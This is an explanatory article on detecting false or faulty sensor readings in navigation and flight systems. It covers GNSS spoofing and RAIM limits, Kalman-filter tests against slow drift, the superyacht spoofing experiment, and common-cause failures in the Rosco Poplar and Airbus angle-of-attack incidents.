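*Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) gives an equivalent condition that is easier to apply. The system must still be able to determine its state after losing any 2q sensors. Detection only requires that it can do so after losing any q. One altimeter is enough to determine altitude, whereas a satellite receiver needs four signals, which gives the following minimum numbers.

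| Aim, with up to f false sensors | Altimeters | Satellite signals |
|---|---|---|
| Detect that something is wrong | f + 1 | f + 4 |
| Identify the false ones | 2f + 1 | 2f + 4 |

For one false signal, these are the five and six satellites that RAIM needs. With ten satellites, a receiver can identify up to three false signals. If four to six are false, it can detect a problem, but the largest group of signals that agree may include all the false ones, and the receiver may then drop genuine signals, as the altimeter computer did. If seven are false, it may raise no alarm. Liu and Papadimitratos's condition for recovering the position from a coordinated attack gives the same numbers.

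These numbers assume that the satellites are well spread and that measurement errors are negligible. Fawzi and colleagues also assume that the computer knows exactly how the machine's state evolves, and that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout. They argue that an attacker needs much longer to take over a sensor than the computer needs to estimate the state. They place no limit on the size of the false readings.

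Under these assumptions, a system can never recover if half or more of its sensors are false. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all systems can recover when fewer than half are false. "Almost all" refers to systems whose numbers are chosen at random, and engineered systems can be exceptions because they have a structure. If a grid with 1,122 meters can have an undetectable error involving only 4 of them, then two false meters in the wrong places make recovery impossible.

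To recover the state, Fawzi and colleagues look for the smallest set of false sensors that would explain all the data. No method can correct more false sensors than this search, but it can be very slow because the number of possible sets doubles with each additional sensor. They therefore propose a faster calculation that minimises the total size of the errors instead, though in some systems it can correct fewer false sensors. Even checking how many false sensors a given system can tolerate remains slow, according to *Sparsity in control problems* (2026), a survey of the field.

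*State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) argues that the limit of one half is too strict, and that a system able to lose any q sensors, rather than any 2q, can recover from q false ones. The result assumes that any two competing explanations involve no more than q sensors between them. This excludes cases like the altimeters, whose readings fit both a false third altimeter and a false first and second, so that the two explanations together involve all three instruments. The stricter limit still applies there unless the computer has some other reason to rule out one of the explanations.

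### Why an attacker is not a fault

Discarding the one signal that disagrees with the rest makes sense when faults are rare and unrelated, because several are then very unlikely to occur at once. But in spoofing, several false signals at once are common, as Moazedi and colleagues note. Someone who can imitate one satellite can often imitate many, so seven matching false signals may be almost as likely as one.

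Bhatti and Humphreys write that "fraud is different from faults" and illustrate the difference with the cruise ship Royal Majesty. In June 1995, shortly after the ship left Bermuda for Boston, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The GPS unit switched to dead reckoning without the crew noticing, and the ship was 31 km off course when it ran aground near Nantucket. Shipbuilders responded by making a second GPS unit standard and a lost signal more obvious on the bridge. Those changes help with a loose cable, but a spoofer's signal reaches both units, and neither loses reception.

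An attacker can also adapt to the other sensors' readings. *Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion*, by Ivanov, Pajic and Lee, studies Marzullo's method in a vehicle whose sensors send their readings over a shared network. A broken sensor's error doesn't depend on the other readings, but an attacker who sees them first can choose a false value that overlaps the fused range and so avoids exclusion. This value can still widen the range, and taking over the most precise sensors can do more damage than taking over the least precise ones.

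The damage is limited as long as fewer than half the sensors are under attack, because the fused range is then never wider than the combined widths of the two least precise correct sensors' intervals. Ivanov and colleagues recommend that the most precise sensors send their readings first, so that an attacker who controls them has seen fewer of the other readings.

A designer who treats every disagreement between sensors as an attack will discard good sensors, because a working sensor may be briefly wrong and then recover. Park, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Security of Cyber-Physical Systems in the Presence of Transient Sensor Faults*, sought to distinguish these brief faults from attacks.

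Some of the mathematics of faults is still useful. Bhatti and Humphreys treat a deception as a special fault that the attacker partly controls. They assume that an attack is under way, rather than estimating how likely one is, and calculate the probability that a ship exceeds its alert limit without a warning under the worst of a set of plausible attacks. The result does not cover attacks outside that set, and an attacker may find one that the designer did not include.

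### How many sensors an attacker can reach

The counting limits apply only when an attacker controls enough sensors, and below that threshold cross-checking works as designed. A defender can therefore estimate how many sensors an attacker could realistically reach and try to keep that number below the threshold.

One defence is to add sources that the same transmitter cannot imitate. Liu and Papadimitratos calculate positions from many combinations of satellite signals, and do the same with Wi-Fi and mobile-phone signals. They use motion sensors to smooth the results and test whether the satellite position agrees with the combined estimates. They do not assume that the Wi-Fi and phone signals are genuine, but an attacker has to imitate several networks as well as the satellites.

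They tested this on a 17-minute walk recorded with a phone in Kista, a district of Stockholm. They then altered the data to simulate an attack that shifted the satellite-derived position by up to 145 m and used three fake Wi-Fi access points. The method detected the attack more than 90% of the time at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The simulated attacker changed only two satellite signals and a few access points, so the experiment does not show how well the method would work against someone who controlled most of its sources.

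Another possibility is to measure the direction of each signal, which the position calculation does not use. The residual test uses only distances, and counterfeit distances can fit perfectly. But genuine signals come from all over the sky, while those from a single transmitter all come from one place. In *GNSS Lies, GNSS Truth*, Psiaki, O'Hanlon and colleagues compare the signals at two antennas to reveal differences in direction, and within a fraction of a second they detect spoofing that standard RAIM would miss.

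The counting rules treat all sensors alike, so they undervalue a sensor that the attacker cannot reach. If the crew knew that nobody could have tampered with the third altimeter, its reading of 1,060 m would show that the other two were wrong. Tian, Li and Zhong (2026), in *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems*, use protected sensors in this way when several others may be false together. Their system also makes small, limited changes to the machine's control commands, chosen so that the readings expected under an attack move away from those that the protected sensors allow. Once the two sets no longer overlap, the system is certain to detect the attack, provided the noise stays within known bounds. They tested the method on a simulated drone with false satellite and lidar data.

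Ships have sensors that do not depend on GPS, including a compass, a log that measures speed through the water, and radar. Bhatti and Humphreys treat these as trustworthy, but they acknowledge that radar and acoustic sensors can also be deceived, and that a fuller analysis would have to consider a coordinated attack on all of them. Even with only GPS under attack, they found that the best combination of compass, speed log and a model of the ship's motion could not reliably expose a subtle deception before the ship was dangerously far off course. The false position can drift as slowly as an ocean current would carry the ship.

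## Checks over time and the problem of slow drift

False satellite signals that all fit one position leave no residuals, so a receiver that examines a single moment cannot detect them. But they may give a position that the machine could not have reached. A ship that was in the harbour a minute ago cannot be 5 km out at sea now, and a computer that tracks the ship's earlier positions and speed can detect the contradiction.

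Navigation systems usually do this with a Kalman filter, a procedure that predicts where the machine should be, compares the prediction with each new measurement and corrects its estimate.

### Predict, measure, correct

Suppose a ship is travelling in a straight line at 5 m/s, according to the log that measures its speed through the water. It gets one satellite position a minute, and the only unknown is its distance along the line. The filter stores an estimate of that distance, here 0 m, and the estimate's likely error, here a standard deviation of 7.1 m.

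The first step is to predict the ship's position, which should be 300 m because the ship should cover that distance in one minute. The log does not measure ocean currents, which may carry the ship a few metres either way. If currents add an error with a standard deviation of 7.1 m, the prediction has a standard deviation of 10 m, because the squares of the standard deviations of independent errors add (7.1² + 7.1² is about 10²).

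The receiver then shows 320 m, also with a standard deviation of 10 m. The difference between a new measurement and the predicted value is called the innovation, and here it is 20 m.

In the last step, the filter corrects its estimate by moving it halfway between the prediction and the measurement, to 310 m, because the two are equally reliable here. The standard deviation drops back to 7.1 m, and the cycle starts again. The Kalman gain is the share of the innovation that the filter adds to the prediction, here one half. It is larger when the receiver is more accurate and smaller when the prediction is more accurate.

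In the innovation test, with the same numbers, the prediction and the measurement each have an error of about 10 m, so the innovation normally has a standard deviation of 14.1 m. Dividing the 20 m innovation by 14.1 m and squaring the result gives 2.0. This is below 10.8, the threshold for one false alarm in a thousand tests, as it was for two altimeters, so the test raises no alarm. It would raise one if the measurement were more than about 46 m from the prediction.

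With several measurements at once, the test statistic is

q = νᵀS⁻¹ν

where ν lists the innovations and S describes their expected spread. Bhatti and Humphreys use this statistic for a ship's position in two dimensions and compare it with a chi-square threshold.

### Why a drift is harder to catch than a jump

If the ship's measured position suddenly moves 100 m away from the prediction, the scaled and squared innovation is 50, almost five times the threshold. A false position that appears abruptly is therefore easy to detect if it is far enough from the true one.

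Now suppose that a steady current carries the ship an extra 5 m forward every minute. The first measurement is on average 5 m beyond the prediction. The filter moves its estimate forward by half of that gap, so its next prediction starts 2.5 m short, and the next gap is 7.5 m. The gap levels off at 10 m, where the filter's correction of 5 m a minute matches the current. A 10 m gap is well within the normal spread and adds only 0.5 to the test statistic. After an hour, the ship is 300 m beyond the position that the log alone would give. The filter has followed it to within about 5 m and has probably raised no alarm.

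That is the right behaviour for a real current. But false signals that moved in the same way would produce the same innovations, and the estimate would then be about 300 m wrong. The log cannot distinguish the two cases because it measures speed through the water, and a current moves the water. In general, a drift is hard to detect when it is smaller than the errors the motion model must allow for. The filter also builds each accepted measurement into its next prediction, so the prediction follows the false position.

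A designer could make the test stricter by allowing for less current, but then real currents would cause alarms.

### Adding up small discrepancies

In the example, no single innovation is remarkable, but all of them are slightly too large. A test can add up the evidence. Tanıl, Khanafseh and colleagues (2017), in *An INS Monitor to Detect GNSS Spoofers Capable of Tracking Vehicle Position*, use the sum of all the scaled squared innovations since the test began:

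qₖ = Σ γᵢᵀSᵢ⁻¹γᵢ

Here γᵢ is the vector of innovations at step i, and the sum runs from step 1 to step k. For the ship, the sum over 100 minutes would average 100 if the model were right, and would exceed 149 only once in a thousand times. A gap of 10 m in every measurement raises the average to about 150, so the test would detect it about half the time. A test of one innovation with the same false-alarm rate would detect it about once in 200 times. The drawback is the delay, because the position drifts by 500 m in those 100 minutes.

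Accumulation works best if the errors that occur without an attack are random from one step to the next. Errors caused by ocean currents are not, because a current that pushes a ship east now will probably still do so in ten minutes. The sum would therefore also raise an alarm for a real current of this strength. A realistic ship model has to allow for persistent drift, which removes much of the advantage of accumulation. In preliminary simulations for their ship model, Bhatti and Humphreys found that a test using one measurement was more powerful than tests combining several, at the same rate of false alarms. They could not prove that this always holds.

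They adjust the time between tests instead. If the tests are too close together, no innovation is large enough to stand out. If they are too far apart, the ship may be in danger before the next one.

A test designed for one pattern, such as a steady drift in one direction, would detect that pattern sooner. Bhatti and Humphreys warn that the more a test assumes about an attack, the more vulnerable it is to an attacker who does something else. They looked for a pair of attack and defence strategies that neither side could improve on alone, but did not find one. They chose the squared innovation because it assumes nothing about the path of the false position. Lee and Van Dyke kept past measurements out of RAIM for a similar reason.

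### The yacht experiment

In June 2013, Bhatti, Humphreys and a colleague tested how well a real ship would cope with spoofing. They had been invited aboard the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 65 m yacht sailing from Monaco to Rhodes. The experiment took place in international waters about 30 miles off Italy, according to *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea*, an article in their university's UT News.

The captain and crew steered the yacht along a series of straight lines. Wind and current pushed it off course, and nobody on board measured either directly. Crews usually infer both from the gyrocompass, the Doppler speed log and GPS. The captain corrected course to keep the displayed position within 200 m of the planned line. The yacht was in open water, but the researchers chose this narrow corridor to represent a harbour approach with underwater hazards.

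The attack had three stages. In the first, the false position drifted sideways slowly enough to pass for the effect of a current. The captain steered to correct the apparent error, and each correction took the real yacht further off course. In the second stage, which began once the yacht was 200 m off course, the researchers made the drift much faster, intending it to be obvious. At 700 m they stopped the drift, and the yacht continued on a line parallel to the planned one.

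UT News reported that the navigation equipment raised no alarm. Humphreys recalled that everyone on board could feel the ship turn, but "the chart display and the crew saw only a straight line".

After the experiment, Bhatti and Humphreys ran their innovation test on the recorded GPS positions and compass headings. The speed log had been out of order, so they assumed a constant 15 knots because the engines had been at full ahead throughout. For a 200 m limit, they calculated that the best interval between tests was about 250 seconds.

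Even with this interval, the integrity risk for the worst-case attack, averaged over the possible starting times between two tests, was 0.8956. The detector would fail to detect about nine out of ten such attacks before the ship left the corridor.

The result for a particular attack depends on when the tests fall, so the researchers tried five timings, 50 seconds apart. None of the five detected the subtle stage before the yacht was 200 m off course, but four detected the aggressive stage before the yacht was 700 m off. The researchers had calculated a risk of only 0.0067 of missing an attack like the aggressive stage, and they attributed the difference to changes in drift speed during the experiment. All five timings use the same recording of one voyage, so they are much weaker evidence than five separate attacks would be.

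The check protects a ship better when the ship has more room. In a calculation for a limit of 3 km, with one false alarm a month, the best interval between tests was about 100 minutes and the worst-case risk was 0.67. The worst-case risk was near zero for limits of 7 km or more and above 0.9 for limits of 400 m or less. The check is therefore least useful in confined waters, where errors matter most.

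Bhatti and Humphreys doubted that any other detector could catch a subtle attack in time using GPS and the standard dead-reckoning instruments (the gyrocompass and speed log) or other navigation sensors common on ships. They recommended adding a receiver that looks for signs of spoofing in the signals themselves, for example by comparing the signals received by two antennas.

Comparing radar with the chart is an underused cross-check on ships. Radar echoes from the shore and from buoys should line up with the chart, and a false position would shift one against the other. Security would improve significantly if crews made full use of this. But tides move the shoreline, charts can be coarse and radar has its own errors, so the two often line up poorly even when nothing is wrong. Many crews do not try the comparison or would not trust it. The coast is also out of radar range for ships more than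 about 20 km from shore.

### Adding inertial sensors

An inertial sensor measures a vehicle's accelerations whatever causes them, including gusts of wind. With these measurements, the motion model relies on fewer assumptions and its predictions are less uncertain, so a false position is less likely to fall within the model's margin of error and go undetected.

In 2014, Khanafseh, Roshan and colleagues combined RAIM with inertial sensors, which supplied the redundancy that RAIM normally gets from spare satellites. They tested the history of the residuals. Summarising the outcome, Tanıl and colleagues from the same group write that a false signal could corrupt the combined position without an alarm if it changed slowly enough. If the attacker also knew the aircraft's exact path, the error could eventually exceed the safety limits.

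Gusts, however, push real aircraft off an exact path, and the autopilot manoeuvres in response to the false position. The inertial sensors measure these movements, but an attacker who does not know about them cannot include them in the false signal. In a 2015 study, the group found that the autopilot's reactions made detection much easier even without wind.

Bhatti and Humphreys objected that the 2014 analysis assumed the test period would line up with the attack, which a defender cannot expect in practice.

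Tanıl and colleagues then considered a stronger attacker who can follow the aircraft's position in real time. They simulated a Boeing 747 on its final approach, with the accumulating test and the worst false signal they could derive mathematically. Any error in the attacker's tracking enters the false signal and increases the sum of the innovations. If the tracking error had a standard deviation of more than 4 mm, the integrity risk stayed below one in a billion, the strictest requirement in aviation. They consider more precise tracking unrealistic with any existing system.

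This result is far better than the yacht's, but it comes from simulation alone, and the guarantee may not hold if the attack starts before the test. Tanıl and colleagues simulated attacks that started after the test began, and these were easier to detect. They also simplified the threshold by treating successive sums as independent, although the sums share most of their terms.

In *Spoofing Detection Using GNSS/INS/Odometer Coupling for Vehicular Navigation*, Broumandan and Lachapelle (2018) add a car's odometer, which calculates distance from wheel rotation, to satellite and inertial navigation.

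### A monitor for aircraft

As spoofing of aircraft has increased, manufacturers have begun to build such checks into their products. *Mitigating GPS Spoofing Threats with Honeywell GPS-Aided Inertial Systems* (2025) describes the Inertial Spoofing Monitor from Honeywell, a large maker of aircraft electronics. The monitor is designed to detect several false satellite signals at once, including sets that agree with each other and so pass RAIM.

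The monitor compares each satellite's measured distance with a prediction from the combined satellite and inertial estimate. It then repeats the check, leaving out one satellite at a time. If some measurement is still unreasonable whichever satellite is left out, a single bad satellite cannot explain the mismatch, and the monitor flags possible spoofing. The system then stops using satellite signals and navigates by the inertial sensors alone, which is called coasting. The position estimate becomes less accurate during coasting, but the aircraft can still navigate.

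Honeywell's engineers followed an industry standard for such systems and tested the monitor in simulated flights starting from 380 places across the northern hemisphere. The false signals lasted between five minutes and an hour. The engineers aimed to detect the attack, keep the navigation output sound and recover afterwards, with a success rate of 99%.

The monitor met this requirement when the false position was offset from the true one by a constant distance of at least 0.3 nautical miles (about 560 m), or moved away from it at a constant speed of about 50 m/s (180 km/h). The monitor could detect slower movement in some cases, depending on its direction and timing.

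A false position that accelerated gradually was the hardest case for the monitor. Over 3,800 trials, the monitor succeeded in 93%, short of the required 99%, though it reached 99.6% in the most favourable variant. Honeywell's engineers note that high success rates require large accelerations, which are probably not typical of real attacks, and they plan further improvements.

The figures show the same difference between jumps and drifts as the ship example. An approach down to 200 feet has a horizontal alert limit of 40 m, so a monitor that reliably detects offsets of 560 m could protect a flight between airports but not that approach. Tanıl and colleagues simulated an aircraft that used very precise satellite measurements corrected by a ground station, whereas Honeywell's engineers modelled a small, light inertial unit and used only the coarser distance measurements.

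### Fused positions in cars

A driverless car also combines satellite positions with data from inertial and other sensors. In 2020, Shen, Won and colleagues found that satellite spoofing alone could mislead such a system. Gradually shifting the satellite position was enough to pull the car's combined position estimate away from its true position, which could cause a crash.

*GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2025) lists the study among real-world incidents, but the study's attacks took place in a simulation of Apollo, a driving platform developed by the Chinese company Baidu. The study is therefore evidence of a weakness in the fusion method, not that anyone has crashed a car this way. In 2022, Gao and Li published a slowly varying deception that could also evade combined satellite and inertial navigation.

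Some later research has looked for sources whose errors, unlike those of inertial sensors, do not build up over time. A position from Wi-Fi or mobile-phone signals is rough, but it is no rougher after an hour, so a slow drift should eventually exceed its error.

Liu and Papadimitratos tested their extension of RAIM to untrusted Wi-Fi and mobile signals on the walk through Kista, using a simulated satellite attack that built up gradually and lasted 130 seconds. Their method improved detection by over 60% compared with a Kalman filter that used only satellite and inertial data. It also did 10% to 15% better than a method that compared positions instead of the distances used to calculate them.

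Their 2025 method uses positions that have already been calculated, because many phones do not give software access to the underlying signals. It fits a smooth path to the last 15 positions from each source, consistent with the measured speed and acceleration, and estimates each path's uncertainty. It then scores how unusual the satellite position is compared with attack-free data. After an alarm, it leaves the suspect position out of later calculations, so that this position cannot pull the next prediction towards itself as it would in an ordinary Kalman filter. Unlike the RAIM extension, it assumes the Wi-Fi, mobile and motion data are genuine.

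Liu and Papadimitratos tested it on the data from the 2020 car study, to which they added simulated Wi-Fi and mobile positions. They also used recordings from Jammertest 2024, an event in the Norwegian village of Bleik where organisers broadcast false signals. There, a vehicle carried four Android phones behind its windscreen at up to 90 km/h.

| | Simulated car data | Phones in Norway |
|---|---|---|
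| Satellite attacks | Simulated | Broadcast |
| Wi-Fi and mobile positions | Simulated, every second | Real, typically every 3 to 10 seconds |
| Detection using only these positions, at 5% to 15% false alarms | 81% to 96% | 36% to 54% |
| Average error of the attacked satellite position | 30 m | 371 m |
| Average error of the method's replacement position, using all sources | 2.9 m | 261 m |

Adding the motion sensors improved detection by up to 7% on the car data and up to 32% on the phone data. They helped most when the false position moved away quickly and much less when the change was subtle. On the car data, the full method detected 88% of false positions at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and almost 99% at a rate of 10%. An ordinary Kalman filter did much worse on the same data.

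The false-alarm rates are high for a machine that has to act on each alarm. The method judges every position separately, so at one position per second a rate of 5% means about three false alarms a minute. Bhatti and Humphreys set a limit of one false alarm a month for their ship. Liu and Papadimitratos did not investigate how to combine successive alarms into a more reliable warning.

The lower figures from Norway are probably the better guide to ordinary phones, because both the attacks and the network positions were real. The method depends heavily on its surroundings. Bleik has few Wi-Fi networks and mobile masts, and the phones went for long stretches without a network position. Most of the false satellite positions in those stretches went undetected.

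## Sensors that depend on each other without seeming to

Comparing a satellite position with a Wi-Fi position helps only if whatever falsifies one does not also falsify the other. RAIM and the altimeter test similarly rely on matching faults being rare. Sensors often lack this independence without anyone noticing, because they may be linked through the wiring, the weather or the software, and an instrument panel does not show such links.

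### What independence is worth

Two sensors are independent if the failure of one does not change the probability that the other fails. The probability that both fail is then the product of their separate probabilities:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

If three sensors fail independently, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance in a given hour, a particular pair has a 1 in 100 million chance of failing in the same hour. Three sensors form three pairs, so the chance that two are wrong, which is enough to defeat a majority vote, is about 3 in 100 million per hour.

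Suppose that a single event, such as icing, can make all three sensors wrong together, and that this happens once in a million hours. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It is a hundredth as likely as the failure of one sensor, but about 33 times as likely as two separate failures in the same hour. An airline that flies 3 million hours a year would have a common-cause failure three times a year, and two separate failures in the same hour about once in 11 years.

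Adding sensors of the same kind does almost nothing about this.

| Chance per hour that most of the sensors are wrong | Three sensors | Five sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Through separate failures | 3 in 100 million | 1 in 100 billion |
| Through the shared cause | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

Making each sensor more reliable protects the vote less than one might expect. In this example, about 1% of each sensor's failures come from the shared cause. If the manufacturer makes the sensors ten times as reliable and the share stays at 1%, two sensors will fail separately at the same time a hundred times less often, but shared failures will become only ten times rarer. The shared cause is then more than 300 times as likely to defeat the vote as two separate failures.

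In the original example, the two risks are equal only if about 3 in 10,000 of a sensor's failures are shared. Confirming a share that small would take records of tens of thousands of failures, so claims that sensors are independent usually rest on arguments about their design. The incidents below show how such arguments go wrong. Most involved no attacker, but a false signal entering at the same point would have spread the same way.

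### One receiver behind every display

On 4 May 2022, the bulk carrier Rosco Poplar passed within 200 m of a reef that ships normally clear by about 1,500 m. It had three GPS units on its bridge, and a specialist coastal pilot was directing it across the Great Barrier Reef at night. According to ATSB's *Near grounding of Rosco Poplar* (2024), the report of Australia's transport accident investigators, the ship was 1,704 m from the position on its displays as it passed the reef.

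The three GPS units fed a switch that passed on the output of only one. That output went to both electronic chart displays, both radars and the AIS unit, which broadcasts the ship's position to other ships and to shore. The box that distributed the signal had two inputs, apparently for two sources, but a split cable fed the same signal into both. Someone could have switched to either of the other two GPS units, but nothing compared them with the one in use. The spare units therefore protected the ship against a receiver that stopped working, but not against one that gave wrong positions.

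The position still matched the radar picture at 02:18 but not at 02:35. The manufacturer thought an internal fault in the antenna was the likely cause. Technicians replaced the old units before investigators could test them, so nobody could confirm this. Spoofing or jamming can also disturb units of that age, but no other ship in the area reported an error.

The error grew from 1,000 m at 02:52 to 1,704 m at 03:11, or about 0.6 m/s. A motion model has trouble catching drift that slow. Tidal streams in the passage can exceed 5 knots (2.6 m/s), so a test against the compass and speed log would have had to allow for large unexplained movements.

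The displays also had an alarm for poor accuracy, but it relied on a figure the GPS unit supplied about itself. Earlier in the night this figure had varied between 1 and 7, and values above 4 had set off alerts. The fault stopped these alerts because, at about the time it began, the figure settled at 1 and stayed there until the unit lost its position altogether.

Several apparent confirmations of the false position came from the same GPS unit. The pilot compared the two chart displays with a portable unit he had brought aboard, which had its own satellite receiver. But he had plugged it into the ship's AIS unit, so it displayed the ship's position instead of its own. The pilot, who had made 1,684 trips through the passage, did not know that a menu setting could prevent this and believed that his position was independent. His software also offered an alarm for when the two positions differed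 by more than 100 m. If someone had enabled it, and the portable receiver was working, it would have sounded long before the ship reached the reef.

At 03:01 the second mate carried out what the ship's procedures called a crosscheck. The mate plotted the ship's position from its distance and direction to a navigation light on another reef, and the plot put the ship exactly on its planned track. However, the mate had read the distance and direction off the chart display, which calculates them from the GPS position, so the plot had to agree with the display wherever the ship really was. The ship was more than 1.3 km from the plotted position.

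The shore service that monitors traffic on the reef also tracked the ship by its AIS broadcasts, so it had the same wrong position. The service's managers had decided in 2015 to close all but one of its five radar stations because AIS had proved reliable. The radars had covered less than a fifth of the area, so keeping them might not have helped here.

Two independent sources on the bridge did show the error. One was the radar, whose echo from a ship ahead, Camellia Island, directly showed where that ship was relative to Rosco Poplar. The radar also drew a symbol for the position Camellia Island was broadcasting, and placed it using Rosco Poplar's own GPS position. The echo and symbol coincided at 02:18 but had separated by 02:35, and the gap kept growing. Between 02:18 and 02:35, the second mate had put that radar on standby to type in the route.

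The other source was a light that appears white to ships in safe water and red to ships too close to danger. By about 02:56 the ship had entered the red sector. The pilot noticed at 03:11 and ordered a turn. About a minute later the GPS unit lost its position, alarms sounded, and the displayed position then jumped 1.7 km to the correct place.

The ATSB found that the pilot and crew had relied solely on GPS and had not kept a proper lookout. The installation made this mistake easier to make, because four or five screens in agreement look like strong evidence. Technicians later rewired the ship so that different instruments can take their positions from different GPS units.

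### Agreement that is too good

A source can also stop taking its own measurement and copy the one that should be checking it. In 1995, the GPS unit on the cruise ship Royal Majesty switched to dead reckoning without anyone noticing. From then on, it calculated its "GPS" position from the last true position, using the ship's compass and speed log.

When a ship's receiver stops working, its position may be calculated from the compass and log instead. A navigator who compares this position with a separate dead-reckoning estimate will find that they agree more closely than when the receiver worked. Both come from the same instruments, and neither accounts for a current pushing the ship sideways.

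In the earlier ship example, the sum of 100 scaled squared gaps averages 100 when the receiver is working. If the receiver silently falls back on the same log, the gaps and their contributions to the sum shrink towards zero within a few minutes. A healthy receiver would produce a sum below 62 only about once in a thousand times. The tests described earlier would miss this because they raise an alarm only when the sum is too large. A second threshold at the lower end would detect the copied data, though a designer would have to allow for receivers that smooth their output.

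Rosco Poplar's equipment responded correctly when its GPS unit lost the position. The label on the chart display changed from "GPS1" to "DR", for dead reckoning, and alarms sounded. The danger came in the hour before, when the unit was still labelling wrong positions as good.

### Two frozen sensors against a working one

Sensors with separate wiring can still fail together if they are exposed to the same conditions. Airbus A320-family airliners have three small vanes near the nose that turn with the airflow to measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wings stall and lose much of their lift. The flight computers use the vanes' readings to keep the aircraft below the stalling angle, even if a pilot tries to pull the nose up too far.

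According to BFU's *Interim Report* (2015), from Germany's air accident investigators, the computers average the three vane readings and reject any that is further from the average than a set threshold. While readings 1 and 2 both pass, the computers use only those two to control the aircraft and keep reading 3 for comparison.

On 5 November 2014, an A321 with 109 people aboard took off from Bilbao. Eight minutes later, as it climbed through air at −35 °C, vanes 1 and 2 froze in position at about 4.5 degrees. Vane 3 kept working. The frozen vanes' reading was close enough to the true value that the computers did not reject any of the three.

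The limit at which the computers intervene falls as the aircraft flies faster. A few minutes later the limit had dropped to 4.2 degrees, so the frozen readings now indicated that the aircraft was too close to a stall. When the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, the computers pushed the nose down. The co-pilot pulled the stick back up to three quarters of the way, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute.

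About a minute after the descent began, the computers rejected a sensor. They rejected number 3, the only one that worked.

If two of three sensors show the same value, the third is always twice as far from the average as they are. Suppose two frozen vanes show 4.5 degrees and the working one correctly shows 1.5. The average is 3.5, so the working vane is 2 degrees away from it and each frozen vane only 1 degree away. The working vane therefore crosses the threshold for deviation from the average first, however accurate it is.

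The commander stopped the descent by pulling the stick fully back, and then had to keep it more than halfway back for most of an hour. People at first suspected the same sensor that the computers had rejected. A failure message named sensor 3, and technicians on the ground suggested checking the readings and switching off unit 3 if necessary. The crew switched it off, which changed nothing, and switched it on again. After reviewing the readings, the technicians wrote that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen. The crew then switched off unit 2. Because the computers had already rejected unit 3, the flight controls changed to a mode without this protection, and the aircraft flew normally to its destination.

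The manufacturer later examined all three vanes with BFU investigators present and found no contamination, damage or defect that explained the blockage. BFU also received several analyses of past flights, meant to show how often single vanes had stuck. The analyses used different methods, and BFU did not know all the details, so the probability of another such event still needed investigation. The case shows how hard shared causes can be to assess, since the investigators knew that two vanes had failed together but could not explain why or estimate how often it would happen.

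Six years earlier, a similar blockage had contributed to a fatal accident. XL Airways Germany flight 888T, on 27 November 2008, was a check flight before the airline returned a leased A320 to its owner, Air New Zealand. Albright's *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* quotes findings by the French investigation bureau BEA that workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft three days before the flight without protecting the vanes. Water got inside sensors 1 and 2 and froze during the cruise, and the vanes stuck at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees within about two minutes of each other. Electric current heats the outer vanes in flight, but nothing heats the inside of the sensor bodies, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of the accident.

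The monitoring system gave no warning. The two vanes agreed, and their readings were normal for cruise. About 40 minutes later, the pilots tried to test the stall protection by slowing down until the computers intervened. BEA's *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation* records that they lost control during this check. The nose had risen to 18.6 degrees, but the vanes still showed the angles at which they had frozen, so the protection never triggered. The aircraft crashed into the Mediterranean, and all seven people aboard died.

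The stall warning sounded 62 seconds before the recordings ended, and BEA concluded from this that sensor 3 was working. BEA's findings explain the accident without assuming that the computers rejected a sensor. By the logic that BFU describes, the computers ignore sensor 3 when applying the protection as long as sensors 1 and 2 pass the comparison. The crew's choices also mattered. They improvised the test at about 3,000 feet, although Airbus's manual specified 14,000, and did not react to a message to adjust the aircraft's trim by hand.

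The same frozen readings also falsified the marks on the speed display that could have alerted the pilots to the problem. These marks show the speeds at which the protections should begin, and the computers calculate them from the angle of attack. With the vanes stuck, the marks were too low and moved down as the aircraft slowed.

One check on board did not depend on the vote between vanes. A flight computer estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, while another system calculated it from the take-off weight and the fuel used. The two weights did not match, and a cockpit screen displayed a message to check the weight, but the crew did not notice it.

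### References that do not share the ice

Icing is only one way to disable several air sensors together. Lima Lopes, Travé-Massuyès and colleagues also list others in *A Review of Fault Diagnosis Techniques Applied to Aircraft Air Data Sensors* (2024): lightning that damages several probes, a dented nose that disturbs the airflow around them, and covers that maintenance staff forget to remove. They expect that other shared causes remain undiscovered. EASA, the European aviation regulator, describes recent incidents in which existing checks missed a common cause affecting two or more air measurements, and has a research project on detecting such failures.

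Steady flight makes the problem worse. Raab and Fezans (2024) point out in *Measuring the Angle of Attack* that a vane frozen in cruise still shows roughly the right value, because the true angle hardly changes. The fault can therefore stay hidden until the aircraft manoeuvres, and another vane may fail in the meantime. If faults stay hidden for ten hours at the earlier failure rate of 1 in 10,000 per hour, two unrelated faults are about 20 times as likely to overlap as to occur in the same hour.

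Raab and Fezans, of the German Aerospace Center, study three ways to check a vane without relying on another vane. All three use the inertial reference system, which is not exposed to the weather.

| Check | What it compares with the vane | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inertial angle | Direction of the aircraft's movement relative to its nose | Leaves out the wind |
| Synthetic angle | Angle needed to produce the measured lift | Needs a precise model of the aircraft, and air pressure readings |
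| Rate of change | How fast the angle should be changing, given the aircraft's rotation and acceleration | Assumes the wind is not changing |

The inertial angle is the simplest. The inertial system gives the aircraft's velocity along its own nose, u, and perpendicular to its floor, w. The angle between them is

α = atan2(w, u)

and the residual is the vane's reading minus this value. A frozen vane produces a residual as soon as the aircraft changes its angle, even if all three vanes have frozen at the same value, because ice on the nose has no effect on the inertial system.

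The drawback is that a vane measures movement through the air, while the inertial system measures movement over the ground. At 230 m/s, a typical cruising speed, an updraught of 10 m/s changes the true angle of attack by about 2.5 degrees but doesn't change the inertial angle. That is more than half the frozen value in the 2014 incident. A threshold wide enough for strong updraughts would therefore miss some frozen vanes, and a narrow one would reject healthy vanes in rough air.

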